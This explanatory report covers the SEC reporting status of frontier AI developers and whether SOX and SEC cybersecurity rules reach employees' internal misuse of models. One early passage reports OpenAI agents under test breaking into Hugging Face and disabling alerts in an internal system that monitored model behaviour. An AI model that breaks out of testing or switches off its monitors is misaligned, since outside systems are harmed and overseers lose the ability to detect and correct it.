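# Public and private status of frontier AI developers, and the internal-control rules that reach them

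## Which frontier AI developers are public companies, and why does it matter for internal controls?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the usual list is Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. As of December 2026, all of them except OpenAI are reporting companies or belong to one. A reporting company must file periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) also requires it to assess some of its internal controls every year and publish the result. Private companies, meaning here those with no duty to file periodic reports, are exempt from that requirement whatever their size.

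Staff at frontier AI developers work with their company's models every day, including models not yet available to the public. If an executive or engineer secretly misused one, for example to trade shares on information it found or to break into a computer system, who outside management would find out? Would a stock listing change the answer?

Answering this question requires four terms, which a tennis club can illustrate. An internal control is a procedure that keeps an organization running according to its rules. The club requires two signatures on any payment above $500, so the treasurer cannot make a large payment alone. An outside audit is a check of the accounts by an accountant who does not work for the organization. Once a year, the club pays such an accountant to compare its books with its bank statements. An audit committee is the part of a board of directors that oversees this work.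 At the club, three board members who are not involved in daily operations choose the accountant and hear the findings without the treasurer present. A usage log is a record of who used something, when and for what, like the sheet members sign to borrow the clubhouse key. An AI developer's log would record the same information about the use of a model.

The two signatures and the accountant protect the club's money. They would reveal that a member let friends in at midnight only if the visit cost the club money and the cost showed up in the books. To catch other visits, the club needs someone to keep the key sheet and someone other than the member with the key to read it.

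SOX deals mostly with company finances, and the control it singles out is internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. As the SEC (2026) explains in a May 2026 rule proposal, Section 404(a) of the act requires management to assess ICFR in the annual report, and Section 404(b) requires the outside auditors of larger reporting companies to attest to that assessment. A listing therefore lets people outside management examine the company, but mainly its accounts. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described going public similarly in an April interview that the Associated Press quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Once a company is public, she said, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you."

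Outsiders sometimes learn what happens inside an AI developer without the help of securities law. In July 2026 OpenAI, a private company, disclosed that AI agents under test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of models and data. It later found that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal system meant to flag odd behavior by its models, according to 中新经纬's *估值下调后，OpenAI将融资目标削减100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business-news report. Anthropic, then still private, went further in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Such evaluators might notice things that a financial auditor would never see. But no securities rule required that promise, and the OpenAI incidents involved misbehaving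 software, which is a different problem from an employee who hides what they did to protect their legal position or reputation.

### Three routes into SEC reporting

The legal meaning of "public" is slightly wider than "listed", though people often use the two words interchangeably. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 has three provisions that can make a company a reporting company, and the SEC lists them together in its proposal.

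Section 12(b) covers companies with securities listed on an exchange such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. Section 12(g) covers companies with enough shareholders, even if no exchange lists their shares. Section 15(d) covers companies that have completed a public offering registered under the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of securities. The offering can be of bonds rather than shares, so a company whose stock all belongs to one family can owe the SEC reports under Section 15(d) if it has sold registered bonds to the public.

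Whichever route applies, a US company then generally files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, usually triggers two of the provisions. The company registers the offering on Form S-1, which leads to Section 15(d), and lists the shares, which leads to Section 12(b). While the shares remain listed, the Section 12(b) duty applies and the Section 15(d) duty is suspended.

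None of this depends on a company's valuation or on how capable its models are. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it announced its draft filing in June, but it did not have to file an annual report with the SEC. Very large private companies used to be rarer. The SEC counts 5,976 companies reporting on its domestic forms in 2024, down from 6,996 twenty years earlier, and notes that private markets regularly raised more capital than public ones between 2009 and 2017. Studies it cites give several reasons companies stay private, consistently including the cost of regulation. This limits the rules' usefulness as a check on AI developers, because a company with enough private funding can postpone being subject to them by delaying its listing.

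### The position in December 2026

The industry can no longer be described as three public companies (Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) and three private ones (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), as it usually was until this year.

| Developer | Best-known AI product | Status, December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot | Reporting company | Listed March 1986 |
| Alphabet | Gemini | Reporting company | Google listed August 2004; Alphabet became its parent in October 2015 |
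| Meta | Meta AI | Reporting company | Listed May 2012, as Facebook |
| xAI | Grok | Part of SpaceX, a reporting company | SpaceX announced the purchase on 2 February 2026 and listed on 12 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Reporting company | Draft filing 1 June 2026; public filing 26 October; listed 19 November |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Private company | Announced a draft filing on 8 June 2026; no listing in 2026 |

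xAI never held an IPO of its own. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought it in a deal announced on Monday 2 February, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. SpaceX paid in stock. Investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, on terms that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). SpaceX was itself private at the time. The purchase moved xAI from one private company into another, and by itself it gave outsiders no periodic reports to read.

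The reports came with SpaceX's own offering. The company filed its S-1 publicly on 20 May, sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each, and began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June. Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, put the proceeds at about $75 billion and Musk's share of the votes at roughly 85%. Some accounts give a total nearer $86 billion because the banks that ran the sale later used an option to take extra shares, which raised the total to $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

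A company that lists makes some of its finances public in the prospectus, the part of an S-1 that goes to investors. SpaceX disclosed a net loss of $4.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, whereas OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making when it announced its draft filing in June. But SpaceX reports its rockets, satellites and AI in a single set of accounts, as Alphabet does with Google's AI work and its advertising business. A loss or an error that would be alarming in a stand-alone AI company may look small beside the rest of such a group, and financial controls are set in proportion to the group as a whole.

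Anthropic went public more directly. It announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and it publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its proposed range, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. It sold 980 million shares for initial proceeds of about $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's record. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, giving the company a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Like Musk, Anthropic's founders seem to have kept firm control of their company, through a special Class F share that Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

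The Associated Press called Anthropic the first major AI lab to become a publicly traded company. That is fair if one excludes xAI, which went public as part of a rocket company. The difference matters in practice to investors and auditors because Anthropic's accounts cover an AI developer and little else.

Beyond these six, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France have grown as private companies. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but a Hong Kong listing does not by itself make a company subject to SEC rules. Alibaba, whose shares also trade in New York, does report to the SEC, and foreign companies that do so must, like domestic ones, provide a yearly management assessment of ICFR.

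### OpenAI's draft filing and its reasons for waiting

In June, OpenAI looked as though it would be the third to go public. On 8 June, a week after Anthropic's notice, it said that it had filed confidential paperwork with the SEC and was announcing this because it expected a leak. It also said that it had not decided on timing and that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company."

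Submitting a confidential draft registration statement does not trigger any reporting duty, and the company can drop the plan at any point. SEC staff review the draft and send comments privately. The company must publicly file a registration statement before it starts pitching the shares to investors, normally at least 15 days ahead, so outsiders would get some warning of an OpenAI listing and a first look at its finances.

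Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported that Friar told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. In an interview on 11 September, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that recent events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment" for a listing and, when pressed, ruled out 2026. That week, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and a nonprofit controls it. Ma also reports that Altman defended this complicated structure by saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its business or its shareholders.

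Altman's argument has some merit, because a listed company answers to many more shareholders and a pause in training could lower its share price within minutes. But safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the delay. The *New York Times* reported in June, well before the September alarm, that OpenAI was leaning toward 2027 and that a top consideration was SpaceX's offering, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then tumbled. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether distant dangers were easier to talk about than present ones. Delay also has a safety drawback that Altman's argument leaves out, since it prolongs the period in which OpenAI need not publish an assessment of its controls.

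Later news also suggests financial trouble at OpenAI. In the autumn, the company set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Kitson (2026) reported on 2 December, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI was struggling to close even the smaller round (*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*).

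Reports now put OpenAI's listing in the first half of 2027, but the evidence is thin. On 1 November, 中新经纬 attributed that timing to one unnamed person close to the company, who said that no date was fixed. A month later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) repeated it as the company's expectation without naming a source.

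## What must a listed company do about its internal controls?

A listed company in the United States has two kinds of duty concerning its internal controls. Some rules require it to have a control that works. Others only require it to describe the controls it has, so a company with very few can comply by saying so. The tennis club, for example, would have to change how it pays its bills if a law required two signatures on large payments. But if the law only required a yearly notice about how the club looks after the clubhouse key, it could carry on without a key sheet as long as the notice was accurate.

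The rules that require reporting companies to have controls mostly concern money, while those about computer systems mostly require companies to describe them. The main rules appear below, roughly in the order that information travels, from the staff who record a payment to the shareholders who vote for the board.

| Duty | Who acts | What it produces | Who sees it | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
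| Books, records and internal accounting controls (Exchange Act Section 13(b)(2)) | The company's staff, daily | Records and approvals | Management and auditors; the SEC if it investigates | Have |
| Disclosure controls | Management, quarterly | A conclusion on whether they work | The public | Have and describe |
| Certifications (SOX 302 and 906) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Signed statements with each 10-K and 10-Q | The public | Describe, with personal liability |
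| Management assessment (SOX 404(a)) | Management, yearly | A report on ICFR | The public | Have and describe |
| Auditor attestation (SOX 404(b)) | Outside auditor, yearly | An opinion on ICFR | The public | Have |
| Audit committee and complaint channel (SOX 301) | Independent directors | Oversight of the auditor; a file of complaints | Mostly the committee | Have |
| Incident report (Form 8-K Item 1.05) | Management | A report on a material cybersecurity incident | The public | Describe |
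| Cybersecurity disclosure (Regulation S-K Item 106) | Management, yearly | A section of the 10-K | The public | Describe |
| Board's role in risk oversight (Regulation S-K Item 407(h)) | The company, yearly | A passage in the papers for the shareholders' meeting | The public | Describe |

### Books, records and access to assets

The bookkeeping duty is much older than SOX and comes from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Congress passed that act after hundreds of companies admitted to questionable payments, many of them made from hidden funds. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, explains in *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* that the duty applies to every US-traded company, whatever its size.

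Section 13(b)(2) of the Exchange Act requires a company to keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. The company must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things. First, staff carry out transactions only as management has authorized. Second, they record those transactions well enough to prepare financial statements and keep track of assets. Third, someone periodically compares the recorded assets with the assets that exist and deals with any difference. Fourth, "access to assets is permitted only in accordance with management's general or specific authorization" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2017).

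The access clause looks like the most promising part of the statute for anyone worried about misuse, because a frontier model is a valuable asset in the everyday sense. How far the clause applies beyond accounting is disputed, and both Mayer Brown and Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's 'Swiss Army statute'* favor a narrow reading. The statute also requires only "reasonable assurance," which it defines as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs.

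Section 13(b)(2) does not require companies to file anything. Managers and auditors see the controls at work, and the public usually hears of a failure only when the SEC brings a case. The SEC can seek a civil penalty from the company without proving that anyone intended a violation. Criminal liability applies to any person, including a junior employee, but only for knowingly circumventing the company's internal accounting controls or knowingly falsifying its books. For willful violations, the maximum is 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine for an individual, or a $25 million fine for a company.

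### Disclosure controls and the officers' certifications

SEC rules require a reporting company to have disclosure controls, which are procedures that collect the information its reports must contain and pass it to senior management in time to decide what to disclose. These controls cover more than internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) does, because the reports also include information outside the accounts, such as lawsuits, business risks and security breaches. Management evaluates disclosure controls every quarter and publishes its conclusion.

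A 2021 case against First American, a title insurer, shows how such controls can fail. A journalist told the company in May 2019 that one of its applications had exposed hundreds of millions of document images, many with personal data. Executives issued a public statement without knowing that their own security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it on schedule. The SEC charged the company with a failure of disclosure controls, and it paid a penalty of $487,616, a small sum for a company of its size. The case did not depend on any error in the accounts.

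Under SOX Section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the disclosure controls. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in ICFR and about "any fraud, whether or not material," that involves management or other employees with a significant role in those controls.

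The fraud clause has no minimum size. If an accounts manager used the company's model to forge a $200 invoice, the two officers would have to report it once they learned of it, even though the sum would not matter to investors. But the clause covers only fraud that involves management or employees with a significant role in financial controls. A research engineer with no such role would normally fall outside it, however serious the misuse, while a senior executive would be covered if the misuse amounted to fraud.

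SOX Section 906, a criminal provision, also requires the same two officers to sign a shorter certificate stating that the report complies with the Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's finances and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing it does not meet those requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was willful. For a false Section 302 certificate, the SEC can seek civil penalties and a ban on serving as an officer or director of a reporting company.

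Both certificates depend on what the officers know. A chief executive who has never heard of a problem can sign truthfully, so Section 302 also makes the officers responsible for the controls that are supposed to inform them. If an executive is personally hiding something, the certificate does little to expose it, but gives prosecutors another charge to bring if it is discovered.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter (LexBlog, *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published*, 2026). A company that switched would file two periodic reports a year instead of four, so its officers would certify half as many. The requirements for disclosure controls, ICFR and certifications would continue, according to the law firm Cahill's summary, *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*.

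### The yearly assessment and the auditor's opinion

Management presents its yearly assessment of internal controls in an internal control report. Section 404(a), reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires management to accept responsibility in that report for maintaining adequate controls and to assess them as they stood at the end of the fiscal year.

SEC rules do not let management call ICFR effective if it has found even one material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. Because the test is whether a misstatement could go uncaught, a company can have a material weakness even if every figure in its accounts is correct. What counts as material also depends on the company's size. A gap that might let $1 million go missing could be a material weakness at a small manufacturer but would be negligible at Alphabet.

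Reporting a material weakness is not an offense, though it can hurt the share price and make borrowing harder. But a company can break the law by leaving the weakness unfixed. In 2019 the SEC charged four companies that had reported material weaknesses for seven to ten years in a row without fixing them, and they paid between $35,000 and $200,000 each. These penalties are modest, so the main pressure to fix a weakness probably comes from investors and auditors.

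To attest under Section 404(b), the outside auditor tests the controls independently. The SEC acknowledged in its May 2026 proposal that this testing makes management's disclosures more reliable and may reveal a material weakness that management missed or mislabeled. The PCAOB inspects auditors' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing reporting companies.

Attestation is also expensive, proportionally more so for small companies, and Congress has exempted many of them. The requirement always applies to large accelerated filers. To be one today, a company generally needs a public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, of at least $700 million. It must also have been reporting for at least 12 months and have filed one annual report. These companies also have the shortest filing deadlines, 60 days after the end of the year for a 10-K and 40 days after the end of a quarter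 for a 10-Q.

The SEC's proposal would require fewer companies to obtain an auditor's attestation of their internal controls. It would raise the float threshold to $2 billion and the required reporting history to 60 months, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* (2026). Companies below either threshold would be exempt, and about a quarter of all reporting companies would become newly exempt. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would still need the attestation, but a newly listed company of any size would not need one for at least five years. Every company would still have to provide the management assessment and the officers' certifications. The comment period closed on 20 July.

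If the SEC adopts the change, only management would publish a judgment on ICFR at the exempt companies. Auditors would still examine the financial statements and consider controls as needed to plan that work, but they would give no opinion on the controls.

### The audit committee and employees who report problems

SOX Section 301 requires listed companies to have an audit committee that management does not control. SEC Rule 10A-3 enforces this through the stock exchanges, which must refuse to list a company without a compliant committee. Every member must be an independent director. Members may not take consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, and they may not be affiliates of the company, a term that covers executives and anyone else who controls it. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and the company must fund any lawyers or other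 advisers the committee hires.

The committee must also set up a way to receive complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including confidential and anonymous submissions from employees. A junior accountant who suspects the chief financial officer can therefore report to the committee without going through that officer. Many companies run a hotline that takes reports on any subject, but the rule does not require them to send complaints outside these areas, such as one about the misuse of a model, to independent directors.

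A company that lacks a proper audit committee faces delisting if it doesn't fix the defect when given the chance. The penalty is severe, so companies comply. But it depends on whether a company has the committee and the complaints procedure, not on how well the directors use them. The committee's files also stay private. Shareholders learn who sits on the committee, how often it met and that it recommended including the audited accounts in the annual report, but not how many complaints arrived or what happened to them.

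Under SOX Section 806, a reporting company may not fire, demote, threaten or harass an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The report can go to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate. An employee who is punished for a report has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can take the case to a federal court if the department has not ruled within another 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for legal costs. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the decision.

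The list of covered subjects matters as much here as it does for the complaint channel. An engineer who reported a colleague for trading on secrets found with a model would have a strong case, because insider trading breaks SEC rules. If the colleague had instead used the model to read an ex-partner's email, the engineer would have to connect that to fraud or to an SEC rule, and might not be able to.

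### Cybersecurity: what a company must disclose

The SEC's rules on computer security are newer and work differently. In 2011 its staff observed that no disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned cybersecurity, although general rules might still require a company to report a risk or an attack. After two rounds of guidance, the SEC (2023) concluded in the release adopting the current rules that companies were still disclosing too little. It added a rule for individual incidents to Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between periodic reports. It also added a yearly disclosure to Regulation S-K, which sets out most of what filings must contain besides the financial statements.

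Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. A cybersecurity incident is an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or through the company's electronic information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. Systems the company uses but does not own also count.

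The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from its discovery. A company could put off that decision, so the rule also requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay." The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include a board committee postponing its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and a company changing its response procedures during an incident to give itself longer.

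The SEC considers an incident material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to give it weight when deciding whether to invest. The agency declined to set a dollar threshold because damage to a company's reputation can matter even when it is hard to measure in dollars. It also said that a company can find an incident material before any harm occurs. Its example was stolen intellectual property that the thief is likely to sell over time. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would fit that example fairly well.

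The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required companies to state whether an intruder had taken or altered data and whether they had fixed the problem. Some companies objected that this would help attackers, and the final rule requires less detail. It also lets a company delay disclosure for up to 30 days, then another 30, if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In extraordinary circumstances the company can wait a final 60 days, but only if the risk is to national security. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC.

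Microsoft filed an early report under Item 1.05. On 12 January 2024 it detected that hackers working for a foreign state had read the email of some employees, including senior leaders. It reported the attack a week later, on the fourth business day, while stating that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. In March it amended the report to disclose that the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code. Several other companies filed Item 1.05 reports on incidents that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to file such voluntary reports under a different item, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

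Failing to file an Item 1.05 report on time can lead to an SEC enforcement case. But because managers have to judge materiality quickly, the SEC included a limited safe harbor from its main antifraud rule. A company that files late also keeps its right to use the short form for selling new shares. Misleading investors carries more legal risk. Unisys, a technology services company, paid $4 million in 2024 to settle charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already been in its systems. The filings in that case were made before the 2023 rules took effect.

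Item 106, the yearly disclosure, requires a company to describe its "processes, if any," for assessing, identifying and managing material risks from cybersecurity threats, according to the current text in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*. A company with no such processes could comply by reporting that it had none, although few would want to publish that.

The description should cover whether these processes are part of the company's wider risk management, whether the company uses outside assessors or auditors, and whether it checks for risks from its suppliers. The company must also disclose whether cybersecurity threats have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. It describes how the board oversees these risks, names any committee responsible and explains how that committee gets its information. It gives the same information for management, including the relevant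 expertise of the people in charge.

The SEC cut back its proposal here too. It dropped a requirement to disclose how often the board discusses cybersecurity, and another to identify any directors with cybersecurity expertise. It also turned down requests to make companies disclose independent security audits or staff training. So investors learn which committee is responsible and who reports to it, but they may not learn how often it receives reports or whether anyone outside the company has tested the defenses.

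Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K is broader and vaguer than Item 106. It requires a company to describe its board's leadership structure and role in overseeing risk in general, normally in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote. The SEC kept it separate from Item 106 because Item 106 covers only cybersecurity risk. No equivalent of Item 106 exists for AI. A company whose board spends a great deal of time on the misuse of its models can mention this under Item 407(h), but companies can also describe risk oversight in general terms and leave AI out, even if their boards spend no time on it.

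### Proposals to change the cybersecurity rules in 2026

Neither cybersecurity rule appears to have changed by early December 2026, but there is pressure to loosen both. In January, SEC chair Paul Atkins (2026) opened a review of all of Regulation S-K in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* and asked for comments by 13 April. He wanted the regulation to bring out material information without making companies disclose immaterial information. Commissioners and other SEC officials have since talked about cutting several disclosure requirements, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

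Five financial trade associations went further in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), asking the SEC to change the rules for foreign companies as well as domestic ones. Their main request, according to Freewritings (2026), was to rescind both Item 106 and Item 1.05. Failing that, they wanted the SEC to narrow the two rules and explicitly protect companies' forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. They argued that Item 106 gives cybersecurity outsized weight because no other risk has its own detailed disclosure rule.

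That is a largely fair description of the rulebook. It could equally support adding rules for other risks, but the SEC is moving in the opposite direction. Its agenda, as LexBlog listed it in July, scheduled a proposal on the "rationalization of disclosure practices" for October. In September, the law firm Hunton expected that the proposal could cover cybersecurity, risk factors and corporate governance (*Hunton's A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies (2026)*). A proposal on executive pay, also scheduled for October, came out in November. SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 106 among the Regulation S-K items that proposal would amend.

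If the SEC rescinded both rules, companies would return to their position before 2023. They would still have to disclose a material break-in if omitting it would make another statement misleading, but they would have no four-day deadline and no duty to name the committee in charge.

### What Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta disclose

In their annual reports for fiscal 2024, the managements of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the three longest-listed developers, concluded that their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) was effective. Their auditors agreed (Ernst & Young for Alphabet and Meta, Deloitte for Microsoft).

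According to the cybersecurity sections of the same reports, similar bodies oversee computer security. Alphabet gave this role to its Audit and Compliance Committee, and Meta to its audit and risk oversight committee. Microsoft's board kept ultimate oversight, with help from its audit committee. At all three companies, directors who oversee the financial auditor therefore also hear about computer security. This is convenient if an incident affects both the accounts and the computer systems, but it adds to the work of an already busy committee. Alphabet later agreed to separate some of these tasks. In a 2025 settlement of a shareholder lawsuit over its compliance with antitrust law, it promised to create a board committee solely for risk and compliance.

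Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a voluntary publication, says that the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's responsible AI policies. A different committee oversees the auditors and receives accounting complaints.

In 2024, some Alphabet shareholders sought a similar written commitment. They proposed that the board add AI oversight to the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold a majority of the votes, so no shareholder proposal can pass if both vote against it.

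## Do these rules cover how employees use frontier models?

These rules mostly do not cover how employees use frontier models. A listed developer can comply with SOX and the SEC's disclosure rules without recording how its staff use its models, and it often does not have to report an employee's misuse of a model. Some AI safety laws explicitly mention internal use, but US securities law applies to it only indirectly, through matters such as an error in the accounts or a false statement to investors.

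In a hypothetical case, a senior researcher at a listed developer has access through her job to an unreleased model. For six weeks she runs it in the evenings to write software for her brother's business. She damages nothing, and nobody notices. Company policy allows the model for work only, but the company keeps no log of who runs it or why. The same amount of computing would have cost an outside customer about $40,000.

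| Duty | Must the company keep a usage log? | Must anyone review it? | Must the company disclose her project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICFR | No, unless the model feeds the accounts | No, with the same exception | No, because the sum is immaterial |
| Disclosure controls | No | No | No, unless it becomes material to investors |
| Item 106 | No | No | No, only its general processes for cybersecurity risk |
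| Item 1.05 | No | No | No, unless it was a material cybersecurity incident |
| Officers' certifications | No | No | Not to the public; to the auditors and audit committee only if it was fraud, the officers knew and she had a significant role in ICFR |

### Why financial controls stop at the accounts

ICFR comes closest to covering her. The SEC's definition, in Exchange Act Rule 13a-15(f), includes procedures that prevent or promptly detect unauthorized "acquisition, use or disposition" of the company's assets. Running the company's machines for her brother's business is, on an ordinary reading, an unauthorized use. But the definition covers only use that could materially affect the financial statements, and $40,000 is too small to do that at SpaceX, whose net loss for the first quarter of 2026 was more than 100,000 times as large.

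Managers and auditors decide which systems to test by working backward from the financial statements. They pick the figures that could be materially wrong, trace each one to the process that produces it, and test the controls in that process. At an AI developer, the cost of computing will almost certainly be one of those figures. The auditor will want evidence that someone checked the cloud provider's invoice against the contract and that only authorized staff could change the ledger. Auditors also care about the ledger system's logs, because someone who could alter entries without a trace could falsify the accounts.

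The auditor cares about the computers on which the researcher runs the model mainly because of what they cost. The company may measure how much computing each team uses, since the costs of research and of serving customers usually appear on different lines of the income statement. Those measurements could show that the research teams used a great deal of computing in March, but not that one researcher used some of it for her brother's software. The accounts would be reliable without that information.

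A bill for model use can be correct even when the use was improper. To catch a researcher who misused a model, the company would need a log of who used the model and someone other than the researcher to review it. An accountant can prepare accurate financial statements without either.

### What the disclosure rules would require

The developer's disclosure controls don't have to catch the researcher's project, because no report has to list breaches of staff policy. The company does need a way for serious problems to reach its executives. If a colleague told the security team about the project, someone would have to judge whether it was serious enough to tell the executives. Six weeks of writing software for a small business would be very unlikely to qualify.

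Item 106 requires the developer to describe how it manages material cybersecurity risks, but it can do that truthfully without mentioning usage logs. The proposed version would have required companies to discuss their efforts to prevent and detect incidents, and they would most naturally have mentioned logging there. The SEC dropped that requirement after companies objected to the level of detail. It also confirmed that it wanted the rule to inform investors, not to influence how companies manage the risk.

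Item 1.05 would apply only if the project were a material cybersecurity incident. The SEC treats even an accidental occurrence as unauthorized, so a deliberate breach of company policy probably counts too. But the occurrence must also jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or information, and writing software with a model doesn't change the model or the company's data. If the researcher had pasted confidential code into the software, confidentiality would be at stake, though a reasonable investor would still be unlikely to care. The four-day deadline also could not start while nobody knew about the project, so the missing log makes it less likely that the company will ever have to report it.

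The two officers' certificates would be truthful, since neither officer knows about the project. Although SOX does not require it, many companies support the officers' signatures by asking department heads to sign sub-certifications, internal statements that they know of no problem in their own area. In this case, the researcher herself could be the one who signs for the research department.

### Three situations in which the rules do apply

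The rules do apply once a model helps to produce the accounts. Suppose the finance department uses an AI agent to match invoices to orders and post the entries to the ledger. The company must control who can change the agent's instructions or replace the underlying model, and decide which entries need a person's approval. Auditors would need a record of what the agent did to trace an entry back to an invoice. If the researcher could edit the agent's instructions so that it charged her computing to a customer, the company would have a gap in ICFR. Even if she never used the gap, it could be a material weakness if much larger sums could be mischarged the same way. But the record would cover only the finance department's agent, so it would not show her using the unreleased model in the evenings.

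Item 1.05 would be more likely to apply if the researcher copied the model's weights to a drive and sold them. When the SEC adopted the rule, it noted that the same incident may be reportable at one company and not at another. Anthropic, whose main product is its models, would probably have to report the theft of its best one. Alphabet has a large advertising business, so its decision would be somewhat harder.

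Such a report might not say much about how the theft happened. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies* points out that a company need not give technical details of its systems or its planned response if disclosing them would hinder its handling of the incident. Item 1.05 also does not require the company to have software that would detect the copying.

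A company can also face legal action over what it has told the public about its safeguards. The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks, is the best guide. Hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to its main product, Orion, and roughly 18,000 customers downloaded it before the attack was discovered in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong password rules and access limits that, according to the SEC, the company did not have in practice.

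On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed, as Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* explains. Assuming the alleged facts were true, as judges do at that stage, he found the statements about passwords and access misleading "by a wide margin," Mondaq reports. SolarWinds had written the Security Statement largely for customers, but investors could read it too.

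AI developers publish many statements of this kind. One of Anthropic's risk reports covers automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code (the company's programming agent), checks of proposed code changes, and the security of model weights. There is no sign that any of this is false. But if a listed developer told investors that it monitored all internal use of unreleased models, the researcher's six unrecorded weeks would be evidence that the statement was false. The SEC would still have to prove that the statement mattered to investors and, for the most serious fraud charges, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

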